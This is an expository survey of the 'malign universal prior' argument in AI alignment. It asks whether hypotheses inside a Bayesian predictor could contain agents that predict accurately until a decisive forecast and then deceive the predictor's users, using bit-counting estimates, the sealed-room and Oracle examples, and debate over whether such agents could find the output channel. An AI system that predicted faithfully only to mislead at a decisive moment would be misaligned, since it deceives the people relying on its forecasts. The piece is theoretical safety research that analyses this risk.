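# Can a predictor model the agents in its data without admitting hypotheses whose agents manipulate it?

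## How a predictor weighs hypotheses, and the two kinds of agent they can contain

A Bayesian predictor assigns probabilities to data it has not yet seen by weighing many hypotheses against one another. A hypothesis is a rule or program that assigns a probability to every possible run of data. The hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses the predictor can give weight to. When people produce the data, by typing, speaking or trading, an accurate hypothesis needs some way to represent them, including what they know and want.

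A class rich enough for that may also contain hypotheses with manipulative agents. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), argued that some short programs contain agents who predict the data well only so that they can later influence whoever relies on the predictor. Mark Xu (2020) wrote out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The question is whether some restriction could keep the hypotheses that represent people and drop the ones that contain manipulators. A restriction is a rule that removes hypotheses from the class or makes their weight negligible. The danger depends on how much weight each sort of hypothesis carries when somebody acts on a forecast, so answering the question takes a little arithmetic.

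### From prior to forecast

The predictor starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. When data arrive, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gave to those data. It then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1, and these new weights are the posterior. The predictor's forecast for the next item is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the posterior.

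Suppose a person repeatedly presses either a left or a right key. One hypothesis assigns a 90% probability to each press being right, another assigns 50%, and each hypothesis starts with weight 1/2. After three right presses, the likelihoods are 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.5³ = 0.125, so the posterior weights are about 85% and 15%, and the forecast for another right press is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84%. The calculation depends only on the starting weights and the probabilities each hypothesis assigns, however the hypothesis arrives at them.

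The usual score for such forecasts is log-loss: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, in bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so log-losses add, and a guarantee follows in two lines. Write m(x) for the probability that the predictor gives to a whole sequence x, p(x) for the probability that one hypothesis gives to it, and w for that hypothesis's prior weight. Since m(x) is a sum of non-negative terms and w·p(x) is one of them, m(x) ≥ w·p(x). Taking logarithms gives:

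total log-loss of the predictor ≤ total log-loss of the hypothesis + log₂(1/w)

*Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey by Sterkenburg (2026), shows that this holds on every sequence and for every hypothesis in the class. If the true hypothesis is in the class with prior weight w, the predictor therefore loses at most log₂(1/w) more bits in total than someone who knew the truth from the start. In the key-press example, the limit is one bit. After three right presses, the predictor has lost 1.23 bits and the 90% hypothesis has lost 0.46, a difference of 0.77.

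The limit on total extra loss is constant, however long the data run on, but it doesn't restrict when the loss occurs. A predictor with ten bits of extra loss to come may incur them through a hundred small errors in the first week or one confident mistake years later.

### The universal prior

A guarantee relative to the best hypothesis in the class is of little use if every hypothesis in the class is bad. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over a class so wide that this is hardly a concern. His universal prior gives weight to every computable hypothesis, meaning every one that a computer program can express. The weight depends on the hypothesis's description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed programming language. A hypothesis of length L gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

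These weights must sum to at most 1, which they do if no program is a prefix of another. This is Kraft's inequality, which Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Each program corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that program. If no program is a prefix of another, the intervals don't overlap, so their lengths can't add up to more than 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

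With w = 2⁻ᴸ, the limit on extra log-loss is L bits. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to write down, the predictor's total log-loss over the whole future is at most 1,000 bits more than that of the true hypothesis. For sequences with no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, a result Leike and Hutter (2015) cite in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

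*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives something close to the preference for short programs without assuming it. It starts with a universal computer that runs on random bits, as if someone had written its program by flipping coins. A hypothesis with a code of L bits then comes up with probability at least 2⁻ᴸ, so short codes get exponentially more weight.

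Sterkenburg doubts how much this achieves, and two of his points bear on manipulation. First, nobody can run the universal predictor. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence on which the predictor never converges, by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less. Second, description length depends on the programming language. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a constant, the length of the translator, but for a particular sequence the description lengths in two suitably chosen languages can differ by any amount. Differences of ten or twenty bits turn out to decide whether a manipulator matters, so the choice of language could decide it too.

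The guarantee does not depend on the uncomputable ideal. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) derives a version for programs with capped length, memory and running time, in which the predictor's expected total loss is at most that of any program within the caps, plus that program's description length. The paper derives another version for Bayesian learning over a neural network's parameters. In this version, the share of parameter space that behaves almost exactly like a given good predictor takes the place of description length, with a smaller share corresponding to more bits. Gradient descent, the method used to train real networks, at best approximates Bayesian learning, so the bound applies to those networks only loosely.

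### Agents in the data and agents that target the predictor

Xu lists four programs that all predict what a certain person will type next. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, the second the whole Earth, and the third the whole universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in that simulation. All four can fit the data equally well. In the first three, the person's behaviour determines the prediction, but in the fourth, the inhabitants of the other universe can change it.

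An *agent in the data* is an agent, such as the person at the keyboard, that a hypothesis represents because the agent's behaviour produced some of the data. An *agent that targets the predictor* is an agent inside a hypothesis that chooses what the hypothesis predicts in order to influence the predictor's users. A *manipulative hypothesis* is one whose predictions such an agent chooses. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a simple universe, Adversaria, where a civilisation runs many simulations of important decision-makers elsewhere and interferes with each simulation just after an important decision. Until the interference, the simulations match reality and the hypothesis predicts perfectly. Wyeth guesses that nothing like this happens in practice, but he no longer finds Christiano's argument obviously flawed.

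A similar distinction applies to the predictor as a whole. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. They propose to train an AI system to predict honestly by keeping the effects of its forecasts out of the training signal. That deals with aims the predictor might acquire for itself. But a predictor with no aims could still give most of its weight to a hypothesis that contains an agent with aims, and Bengio and colleagues list "a posterior explaining the data through a hidden strategic actor" among the possible sources of dangerous output. Their main argument is that sustained harm would take many coordinated departures from the exact posterior, and that such patterns are rare. They assume that the exact posterior's forecasts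 are safe enough when released behind a safety check. If a manipulative hypothesis dominates the exact posterior, safety depends entirely on that assumption.

A *predictor-aware agent* falls between the person at the keyboard and the civilisation in Adversaria. It is an agent in the data that knows of the predictor and acts with it in mind, such as an author who writes for AI readers and may hope to influence the systems that learn from the text. The author still wrote that text, so an accurate hypothesis has to predict it, including the motives behind it. The author influences the predictor by changing what happens, whereas an agent that targets the predictor from inside a hypothesis changes only the forecast.

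### A working criterion: changed use

These definitions can be brought closer to a test by using a general account of how to recognise agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably charge a different price. A rock that happens to block a pipe will not change size if the pipe gets wider. The paper's worked example is a mouse on a strip of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times in ten. If the cheese is instead on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse learns this, the mouse goes left.

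To test whether a hypothesis is manipulative, we can ask whether it would predict differently if only the use of the forecast changed. For example, a government might plan to act on the forecast, or a clerk might be going to file it unread. A hypothesis that simulates a person typing gives the same probabilities in both cases, because the typing does not depend on what happens to the forecast. A manipulative hypothesis gives different probabilities, because an agent that targets the predictor has no reason to distort a forecast that nobody will read.

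The word "only" needs care, because how a forecast is used can affect the event in ordinary ways. The author who writes for AI readers would write differently if told that no AI system will read the text, and an honest hypothesis about the author should change its prediction to match. A published forecast of a bank run can start the run. Bengio and colleagues handle cases like the bank run by treating the release of a forecast as an intervention, so that the predictor estimates what will happen given that release. The criterion can avoid the problem by holding fixed everything that produces the data, including what people in the data believe about the predictor, and varying only what happens to the forecast afterwards. An honest hypothesis about an author who is aware of the predictor then gives the same answer whatever happens to the forecast.

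A hypothesis is a fixed program, so it returns the same output for the same input whatever anyone does with the output. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by their definition, although the thermostat together with its designers is. To apply the criterion to a hypothesis, one has to change the program itself, altering the facts about the predictor's users from which the agent reasons, and run it again. The criterion therefore defines the difference, but applying it to a long program that nobody can read is much harder.

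### The sealed room

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor describes people who build an inductor (a predictor of the kind described above), feed it a sequence of bits from a sensor, and ask for the next bits. A person in a sealed room will produce those bits after thinking for a year, so the users get the benefit of that thinking now by reading the forecast. The trouble comes from alien civilisations that guess the record so far and arrange for copies of it to continue with bits they choose, such as a manipulative message. Taylor remarks that this setup is probably not the best way to use an inductor, but it suits the criterion well because, if no forecast gets into the room, what the person says cannot depend on how anyone uses the forecast.

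A simplified case has two hypotheses and one decisive bit. The users want to know whether to switch on a certain machine, and the person, after a year, would say no. The honest hypothesis simulates the person and takes 1,000 bits to write down. The manipulative hypothesis contains an agent who wants the machine on, and takes 1,010 bits. Both give the same probability to every bit of the past record. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the honest hypothesis predicts "no" for the decisive bit with certainty, and the manipulative one predicts "yes" with certainty.

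Under the universal prior the weights are 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the honest hypothesis. Each new bit of the record multiplies both weights by the same likelihood, so the odds stay the same however many bits come before the decisive one. At that bit the manipulator has 1/1,025 of the total weight, about 0.1%. The users see a 99.9% chance of "no" and leave the machine off.

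If the lengths are reversed, so that the manipulative hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and the honest one 1,010, the past record and the predictor's performance on it stay the same, but the forecast becomes 99.9% "yes". A year later the person comes out and says no. The manipulative hypothesis gave that answer a probability of zero, so it loses all its weight, but by then the machine has been running for a year. The guarantee still holds, because it allows up to 1,010 bits of extra loss and the false forecast added only about ten.

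More generally, if the manipulative hypothesis is d bits longer than the honest one, its share of the forecast at the decisive bit is 1/(1 + 2ᵈ).

| Length of the manipulative hypothesis, compared with the honest one | Its share of the forecast at the decisive bit |
|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | 0.0001% |
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% |
| 3 bits longer | 11% |
| the same | 50% |
| 3 bits shorter | 89% |
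| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% |

A real hypothesis class contains many hypotheses of each kind, and their weights add. If 1,024 manipulative hypotheses are each ten bits longer than the honest one and all predict the same answer, their combined weight equals that of the honest one.

In the comments under Wyeth's post, one reader finds the limit on total error reassuring. Another replies that a manipulator also predicts well on average and can time its false forecasts. The reply is right about this narrow point, since the reversed case above stays far inside the limit. The limit does restrict how often a manipulator can mislead, although in the sealed room it needs to do so only once. Suppose a manipulator starts ten bits ahead of the honest hypothesis and, on some occasion, gives a probability of only 1/4 to what then happens, while the honest hypothesis was certain of it. The manipulator's lead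 shrinks by two bits, and after five such occasions the odds are even.

So a good deal depends on which hypothesis is shorter. The manipulative one might be shorter if a simple universe that evolves agents takes fewer bits to specify than a particular person in ours. But a manipulator may need everything required to predict the person as well as its own machinery, in which case the honest hypothesis would be shorter. Nobody has written out either program, and the figures of 1,000 and 1,010 bits are only for illustration.

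### Two tests for a restriction

A restriction has to keep the predictor accurate on data that agents produce. The log-loss guarantee bounds how much accuracy the predictor can lose, and the bound depends heavily on how the restriction works. Lowering the prior weight of the honest hypothesis by a factor of about a million raises the limit on total extra loss by 20 bits, no matter how much data follows. But if the restriction removes every hypothesis in which people make plans, and the best remaining one loses an extra hundredth of a bit per symbol, the extra loss reaches 10,000 bits after a million symbols and keeps growing.

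It also has to exclude agents that target the predictor. A manipulator gives up little for a single decisive bit, so poor accuracy on average doesn't protect the predictor. Having few manipulative hypotheses doesn't protect it either if they are short. Protection depends on their combined weight when the predictor is used. Keeping their share of a forecast below one in a million requires honest hypotheses to outweigh them by about 20 bits.

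Either test is easy to pass alone. A class that contains only fixed frequencies, like the 90% and 50% of the key-press example, has no agents in it but predicts people badly. The unrestricted universal prior predicts people as well as any program can, up to a constant, but whether manipulators dominate it is disputed. Predictor-aware agents make the tests hard to pass together. A rule that excluded every hypothesis in which someone thinks about the predictor would exclude the civilisation in Adversaria, but it would also exclude the only accurate hypothesis about the author who writes for AI readers.

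## The view that a class able to express people can express manipulators

In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that a class of hypotheses able to express people can also express manipulators. He imagined an AI system that records bits from a camera and uses the universal prior to predict the next ones, while people make economically important decisions based on the predictions. He concluded that most of the weight would then probably go to hypotheses in which someone in another universe chooses the predictions. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) adds examples and rough numbers, and later writers have extended the argument to predictors that do not use the universal prior.

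### From a short program to a manipulator

A manipulator can arise without anyone designing it. The argument starts with a short program that describes a simple universe with a few fixed laws and a starting state. Christiano guessed that some Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes) with only two to four internal states could run a universe rich enough for life. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. If such a universe runs for long enough, life may evolve somewhere in it, and agents that seek influence would tend to spread until they controlled much of it.

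To count as a hypothesis, the program also needs an output channel, which is a rule that turns events in the universe into a string of predictions. In the Game of Life, the rule might read one particular cell every thousand steps. For our universe, Xu imagines a program that outputs a 1 or a 0 every hour from the year 2100, depending on whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. Anyone who could move the iron would control part of the universal prior, though that part would have almost no weight because the rule takes many bits to state. But inhabitants who understood their physics could look for rules that take few bits, such as reading a cell close to where the first live cells were, and take control of several such places at once.

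The inhabitants might try to influence the universal prior's forecasts because someone elsewhere may base decisions on them, which would give the inhabitants some control over those decisions. They simulate other civilisations, find the ones that use such predictors, and work out what data those predictors receive. They write these data into their output channel, so the short program predicts the camera's data well. When enough depends on a forecast, they write whatever bits serve their aims. The program needs no instruction to deviate at that point, because the deviation follows from the inhabitants' aims, just as the accurate predictions did. Xu therefore argues that the deviation adds nothing to the description length.

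Christiano later retold this as a story about our descendants, who discover after a very long time that a Turing machine with 22 states completely describes our physics. They have simulated huge numbers of civilisations and know that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with machines of this kind, so they take the discovery as a hint that our world may exist inside somebody's calculation. They spend a tiny fraction of their resources trying to influence that calculation, though they never find out whether they succeed. They run high-energy experiments unlike anything that occurs naturally, build vast structures and set up enormous numbers of cameras, because for each of these there is a possible output rule that would read it.

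Manipulators with opposing aims might cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest interested civilisation could far outweigh the others and so dominate a given decision. If a hundred equally simple ones disagreed, each could act with a probability of 1% and still expect a hundredth of the gains. Christiano expects them to strike bargains. These replies assume a lot about civilisations that cannot talk to one another. But cancellation probably would not help the predictor's users much, because a forecast averaged over manipulators with opposing aims still would not show what the person in the sealed room will say.

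### Counting the bits

The honest hypothesis has to specify our physics, which takes P bits, and the camera's address, which takes A bits. The address specifies where and when to look and how to turn what is there into the camera's output. It could be long, because picking out one cubic centimetre of the observable universe by its coordinates takes about 290 bits, and picking out one second of the universe's history takes about 60 more. Describing how the camera works takes further bits.

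The manipulative hypothesis takes U bits to specify the physics of its universe, C bits for an output channel that the inhabitants can control, and D bits to account for the chance that they never try to manipulate the predictor. If only one such civilisation in a thousand tries, D is about 10. Christiano thinks D would be small because even a civilisation with other priorities could choose to try with a probability of 1%, which would make D about 7.

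It still has to pick out the right camera. The inhabitants cannot aim at every sequence, so suppose they pick one at random. They use the weights that physics-plus-address hypotheses would give, but consider only sequences that feed an important forecast. If those sequences make up a fraction 2⁻ˢ of the total weight, leaving out the others multiplies the chance of each by 2ˢ. The inhabitants then pick our camera's sequence with probability 2⁻⁽ᴾ⁺ᴬ⁻ˢ⁾, so specifying that choice takes P + A − s bits.

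| What the program has to specify | Honest hypothesis | Manipulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | P | U |
| Where to read the output | A | C |
| That the inhabitants try | none | D |
| Which sequence they output | none | P + A − s |

Subtracting one column from the other gives the number of bits by which the manipulative hypothesis is longer:

d = U + C + D − s

P and A drop out. A long address does not in itself favour the manipulators, because they have to single out the same camera. Their only advantage is s, the number of bits they save by ignoring everything that doesn't feed an important forecast. Suppose U + C is 60 and D is 10. If s is 80, the manipulative hypothesis is ten bits shorter and makes up 99.9% of the forecast in the sealed-room example. If s is 60, it is ten bits longer and makes up 0.1%.

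### The anthropic update

The saving s is known as the anthropic update, an adjustment for the fact that someone is using this sequence to make an important forecast. The honest hypothesis gets no such saving, since an important camera is no easier to locate from the laws of physics than an unimportant one. Wyeth traces this to a gap in Solomonoff's method, which has no built-in preference for universes that contain something running it. The lack of such a preference seems unreasonable, because anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it. Wyeth thinks the gap makes the argument somewhat more credible.

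The size of s is hard to estimate. Xu estimates two parts of it. The first arises because manipulators can ignore every predictor whose programming language makes their universe complicated. He guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits. The second saves ten more bits if one decision in a thousand is important. Christiano gets about 50 bits in an example where one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing.

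Xu's estimate for the manipulators' own universe is larger than any of these. He allows 4 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern inside an eight-by-eight square and 2 for the output channel, and rounds up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. These figures make the manipulative hypothesis roughly 80 to 100 bits longer than the honest one, so its weight is negligible. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the least certain. Xu points out that a pattern of ten live cells can grow forever and that a twelve-cell pattern copies itself in a related game, but nobody has found a small pattern that leads to intelligent life.

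Xu reaches the opposite conclusion because he compares the 16 bytes with the information in the predictor's data, which he thinks will include at least a megabyte about the situation by the time the predictor informs an important decision. Any program that fits those data, he argues, must be at least a million bytes long, which leaves plenty of room for a universe full of manipulators. This comparison doesn't settle much, because a short program can generate a great deal of data and the honest hypothesis must account for the same megabyte. Xu admits that the reasoning may be backwards.

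A better case for the manipulators is based on the address. Xu's fractions compare universes with one another and decisions with one another, but leave out the places in a universe where nobody is deciding anything. Suppose the history of our universe includes a billion important forecasts. Choosing one from a list of them takes 30 bits, whereas the coordinates alone took 350. Saving 320 bits would more than offset Xu's 128, and also Christiano's much lower figure. He thought it plausible that manipulators start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting, which puts U + C + D at no more than 20 to 30 bits.

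Xu suggests a defence against the part of the saving that comes from the programming language. The predictor's designers could let precise historical details determine its language, so that manipulators would have to simulate that history to know which predictor to prepare for. Manipulators that could not simulate it would lose the 20 or 30 bits but keep whatever they save on the address.

### A program that selects without agents

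If most of the saving comes from looking only at important forecasts, a program without agents could make the same saving. It would run through possible universes, find the sequences that feed important forecasts and pick one in the same way as the manipulators do. If the instruction to do this takes G bits, the program's total length is G + P + A − s, and s cancels when we compare it with the manipulative hypothesis. Manipulators dominate only if U + C + D is smaller than G.

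In a long exchange with Christiano, one critic guessed 30 bits for G, the program without agents, and 96 for the manipulators. The 96 consisted of 18 bits for life to emerge, 18 for the output to begin only after life had emerged, 40 for a correct guess about the channel, 15 for a decision to output important sequences and 5 for a decision to deviate later. On these guesses, G would outweigh the manipulators by 66 bits. But his ranges were wide, from 18 to 100 bits for G and from 18 to 150 for the channel.

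Christiano's first answer was that a program that looks for users of a certain prior has to describe that prior in the prior's own language, and even a simple interpreter for a language usually takes far more bits than the simplest universes that can be written in it. The critic thought the same overhead would apply to the manipulators, since a universe in which advanced life evolves must also be able to support general computation. Christiano's second answer was that a program could search for messages instead of decisions. Civilisations that wanted such programs to find them would build something conspicuous, and "find the conspicuous thing" may be shorter than "find the important decision". The critic's first impression was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, a difference that could let either hypothesis dominate.

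### Giving the predictor the same information

If manipulators succeed by using a fact that the predictor ignores, an obvious fix is to build that fact into the predictor. Taylor considers an inductor that treats itself as a physical object. It searches the universe for inductors that have received these data and predicts what such inductors receive next, rather than searching for a program that prints the data.

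This removes the advantage manipulators got from having a short description, but they can still influence the inductor's predictions if they make enough copies of it. The alien civilisations in Taylor's example can build inductors of the same type and feed them the doctored record. If there are 999 copies for each original, and the inductor assigns equal probability to being any of the 1,000, it gives the aliens' bits a probability of 99.9%.

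Taylor argues that telling the inductor to disregard simulations may not be enough, because the aliens might use real planets. They could use some of the many galaxies for "zoos", planets like those where life evolves naturally, except that microscopic robots influence what the person in the sealed room says. A hypothesis that places the inductor in a zoo describes a real room with a real person typing, so a restriction on simulated worlds would not exclude it. The hypothesis is still manipulative by the test of changed use, because if the original inductor's forecast were going to be filed unread, the aliens would have no reason to interfere with the copies, and the hypothesis would make a different prediction.

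People on a natural Earth may go on to affect more of the universe than people in a zoo. Taylor therefore considers giving more weight to inductors whose users make more consequential decisions. The designers would then have to specify which parts of the universe matter before the inductor has learned anything about it. If they overvalued some region, the aliens could give the zoos access to it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting this measure of importance right, and reports that Christiano was too. A commenter objected that nobody needs to design such a measure, because an agent with the right goals would care most about the cases where it has most influence. But the commenter added that a plausible way to give a system the right goals is to have it infer them from people's behaviour, and manipulators who can distort its predictions about people can also distort those goals.

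### The argument without description lengths

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without relying on short programs. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI system that honestly tries to forecast what its users will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation, and asks the Oracle how likely humanity's President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in to the aliens' territorial demands.

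By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased. But the Oracle also considers that simulating only itself and its inputs would take little compute, so there may be millions of simulated crises for every real one. The most likely reason to run them is to influence real Oracles that reason this way. The Oracle estimates what the civilisations running such simulations tend to want, and finds that their values are closer to the aliens' than to ours. In most simulations, then, the simulators will show it a satisfied President only if humanity gives in, so it predicts that the President will be satisfied if humanity gives in.

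The simulators here can live in a universe much like ours. They only have to run more simulations than there are real cases, so it no longer matters whether life arises in very short programs or can control an output channel that is simple to specify, and Matolcsi regards both questions as distractions.

Matolcsi thinks the humans made two mistakes. First, they relied on a system whose probabilities differ from theirs for good reason. A farmer on the border can argue that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle, but the Oracle cannot determine whether he exists outside the text it receives. Second, and more seriously, they asked for a probability when the stakes vary enormously between cases. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for each real one, and the real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The Oracle puts the chance that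 its own crisis is real at about one in a million, yet the real case should still count a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together. Matolcsi therefore thinks people should act on expected value. This is close to Taylor's importance weighting and needs similar knowledge of what matters. It changes the question people put to the predictor, but not the hypothesis class.

The argument applies to more predictors than Christiano's does, but it assumes more about what the predictor does, because it relies on the Oracle working out where it probably is and who might be simulating it. A predictor that weighs programs to predict the next key press would have the problem only if some of those programs did that reasoning and had enough weight. Matolcsi expects that none of this will matter in practice in the intermediate term, because more ordinary difficulties in building a truthful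 Oracle will come first.

A review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes a similar argument but is more specific about which predictors are at risk. The reviewer says a predictor is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well enough to estimate which civilisations exist and what they want. Direct reference to observations matters because each hypothesis then needs a bridge rule, a statement that connects its physics to the predictor's inputs, such as the camera's address. Simulators can make their bridge rule short by writing the inputs into the simplest places they control. The reviewer expects the problem to affect neural networks and priors that penalise slow programs, but supports this with an allegory and leaves the formal analysis for later.

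### Reasoners with a better prior

Xu illustrates the general pattern with an invented programming language, python^10, which deletes any character of code that does not appear ten times in a row. Written directly, most programs would be about ten times longer in python^10 than in ordinary Python. But Python has a command, exec, that runs a piece of quoted text as a program, and python^10 does not change quoted text. The shortest way to write almost anything is therefore to write exec with each letter repeated ten times and put an ordinary Python program in the quotation marks. If python^10 had some safety property that Python lacks, almost none of its shortest programs would have it.

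Christiano later argued that broad priors in general have this feature. They contain good ways of predicting in a direct form, as programs that predict the data, and in an indirect form, as programs that describe a reasoner who then predicts the data with a prior of their own. Suppose that the reasoner takes k bits to describe and gives the data probability q, and that the direct hypotheses together give them probability p, with their prior weights included. The reasoner outweighs them when

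log₂(q/p) > k

A reasoner who takes 60 bits to describe and makes the data 100 bits more probable would win by 40 bits.

Christiano expects reasoners to manage this because picking a program at random is not a very good way to start. A reasoner who thinks for a while, even without knowing anything about their particular world, can set aside hypotheses that don't explain why the reasoner exists or in which nothing the reasoner does matters. They can also find a better measure of simplicity than the length of a program in an arbitrary language. The anthropic update is one such improvement, and there may be others.

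A reasoner with a better prior might simply want to predict well, so it need not be a manipulator. Christiano worries that agents with very different aims would all predict well as long as somebody checks their predictions, and that some of those aims may be easier to specify than a sincere interest in accuracy. That is possible, but the step from reasoner to manipulator depends on how many bits each aim takes to specify, and nobody has counted them.

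His preferred remedy is to improve the predictor's own prior until no reasoner inside it could do predictably better. Manipulators would stay in the class but lose their advantage, so this does not restrict the class in the usual sense. He thought the argument applied to neural networks as well as the universal prior, but said it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice.

### What this implies for a restriction

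An accurate hypothesis about the person in the sealed room has to follow a year of thought, in which the person may do mathematics, make plans and wonder what strangers want. Suppose a class expresses this hypothesis as "run this mind in these surroundings and output what it writes", and allows any mind and any surroundings. Then the class also contains a program whose mind lives in another universe and wants to mislead a predictor. Both programs use the same capacity for general reasoning. A rule that removed only the second would have to depend on what the mind wants, because a ban on topics would also remove accurate hypotheses about people who write about those topics, such as Matolcsi.

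The argument so far shows that the class contains manipulators. The universal prior gives them some positive weight if at least one computable universe produces them and outputs what they write. Whether that weight is large enough to matter depends on guesses: that life arises in programs of a few dozen bits, that it can control a channel with a short description, that it cares enough to try, and that no program without agents makes the same selection in fewer bits. In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) questions a further assumption, that anyone inside a hypothesis could understand the predictor well enough to control it with less computing power than the predictor takes to run. The arguments of Taylor and Matolcsi avoid the guesses about very short programs, but only for predictors that reason about where they are.

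So a restriction that still lets the predictor model the person in the room will probably have to work by giving less weight to hypotheses that contain manipulators. It would have to make the other universe, its long history or the manipulators' calculations add more bits than they save.

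## The view that manipulators could not find or compute the predictor

To influence a forecast from inside a hypothesis, Christiano's manipulators have to work out which of their actions end up in the hypothesis's output, and what a predictor in a world they have never seen will do with that output. Some writers think they could do neither. If so, manipulative hypotheses would carry little weight even in an unrestricted class, and there would be no need to restrict the class to remove them.

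### Guessing which actions reach the output

The critic who traded estimates with Christiano first wrote a response to the 2016 post that treats each hypothesis as a Turing machine with several tapes. The machine calculates on work tapes, where the inhabitants live, and writes its predictions on an output tape that it can never read. Nothing on the output tape can affect the work tapes, so the inhabitants could study their universe forever without finding evidence about which events the machine writes out.

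Reasoning from the prior doesn't help them either. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable machine with the same physics that writes a 0. The critic later gave an example with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, a 1 or nothing. Inhabitants who understood their physics perfectly would still face 3⁸⁰ equally likely output rules. However intelligent they were, their chance of guessing the right one would be about 1 in 2¹²⁷.

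The one clue he allowed the inhabitants was their own survival. If somebody runs these machines to predict data and stops each one at its first error, inhabitants who still exist can infer that their output has matched the data so far. He thought this gave them a reason not to interfere with the output, since a false prediction would end their world. He also thought that a machine with a lot of weight would be unlikely to take its output from a simple, conspicuous spot, because a much simpler machine could produce whatever happens there. The output would more likely record the complicated parts of the inhabitants' society, which are hard to rearrange. The best plan he could think of for such a civilisation was to make its own world work the way it wanted outsiders to think worlds work, for example by rewarding virtue.

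Christiano answered that the descendants in his story don't need to know which output rule applies to them. The same physics occurs in a vast number of machines with different output rules, and our descendants take the same actions in all of them. They try to make as many of these machines as possible output the record so far, followed by the bit they want.

The symmetry between 0 and 1 is then not a problem for the manipulators. Suppose the record is 0110 and they want the next bit to be 1. They send 01101 as a series of photons, with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A machine that swaps the two frequencies outputs 10010, which contradicts the record at the first bit, so the predictor gives it no weight. Any machine that decodes the photons bit by bit and reproduces the record correctly also outputs the final 1.

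Christiano also argued that the honest hypothesis needs its own output rule. A rule that reads one particular camera on Earth is one among very many, and nobody built the camera to be easy to find. He supposed, as an illustration, that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of output rules read the camera, while 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. In the Game of Life, a file on a hard drive would be a scattered pattern of moving cells, and a rule for reading it would be long. A civilisation could instead make a single cell display the same data over consecutive steps, and could use many other channels at the same time. The camera comes earlier in history, when there is less else to find, but Christiano thought this advantage was small.

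Let p(r) be the prior probability of output rule r, and let q(r) be the probability that the inhabitants write their message where rule r will read it. If they use one channel, their chance of reaching the output is the sum of p(r)q(r) over all rules, which cannot be more than the largest p(r). The critic is right that intelligence can't raise their chance above this limit. But intelligence can help them find a channel whose p(r) is close to the largest, whereas the camera's channel was not chosen for its p(r).

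But the manipulators also have to single out our camera, so comparing 600 bits with 1,000 is incomplete. With a billion important forecasts at 1,000 bits each, the anthropic update saves them about 970 bits. If the channel takes 600 bits and the chance that they never try takes 10, they have a net advantage unless their universe takes more than 360 bits to specify. If the update saved only 500 bits, they would have a net disadvantage however simple their universe was.

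In the comments, the critic conceded that writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in the universe makes it somewhat more likely to appear in the output, so the inhabitants are not completely ignorant. He still objected to how often Christiano's civilisation acts on a guess or a coin flip. If a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive, buying it with a probability of 1% cuts the average cost to $1, but it also means getting the shoes only one time in a hundred. Christiano replied that influence over a forecast isn't proportional to weight. Manipulators who outweigh the honest hypothesis by 1,000 to 1 control 99.9% of the forecast, and if they halve their weight by trying only half as often, they still control 99.8%. The arithmetic is correct, but it helps only manipulators who start with a large lead. If they start out behind by 1,000 to 1, halving their weight halves their influence.

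In this exchange, Christiano's case that inhabitants could reach the output seems stronger than the critic's case that they could not. It is less clear that they would want to. The critic guessed that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would do so only to keep their world running, and so would never make a false prediction on purpose. Christiano thought they would be wrong to believe that their existence depended on the output, but he named motivation as his main uncertainty.

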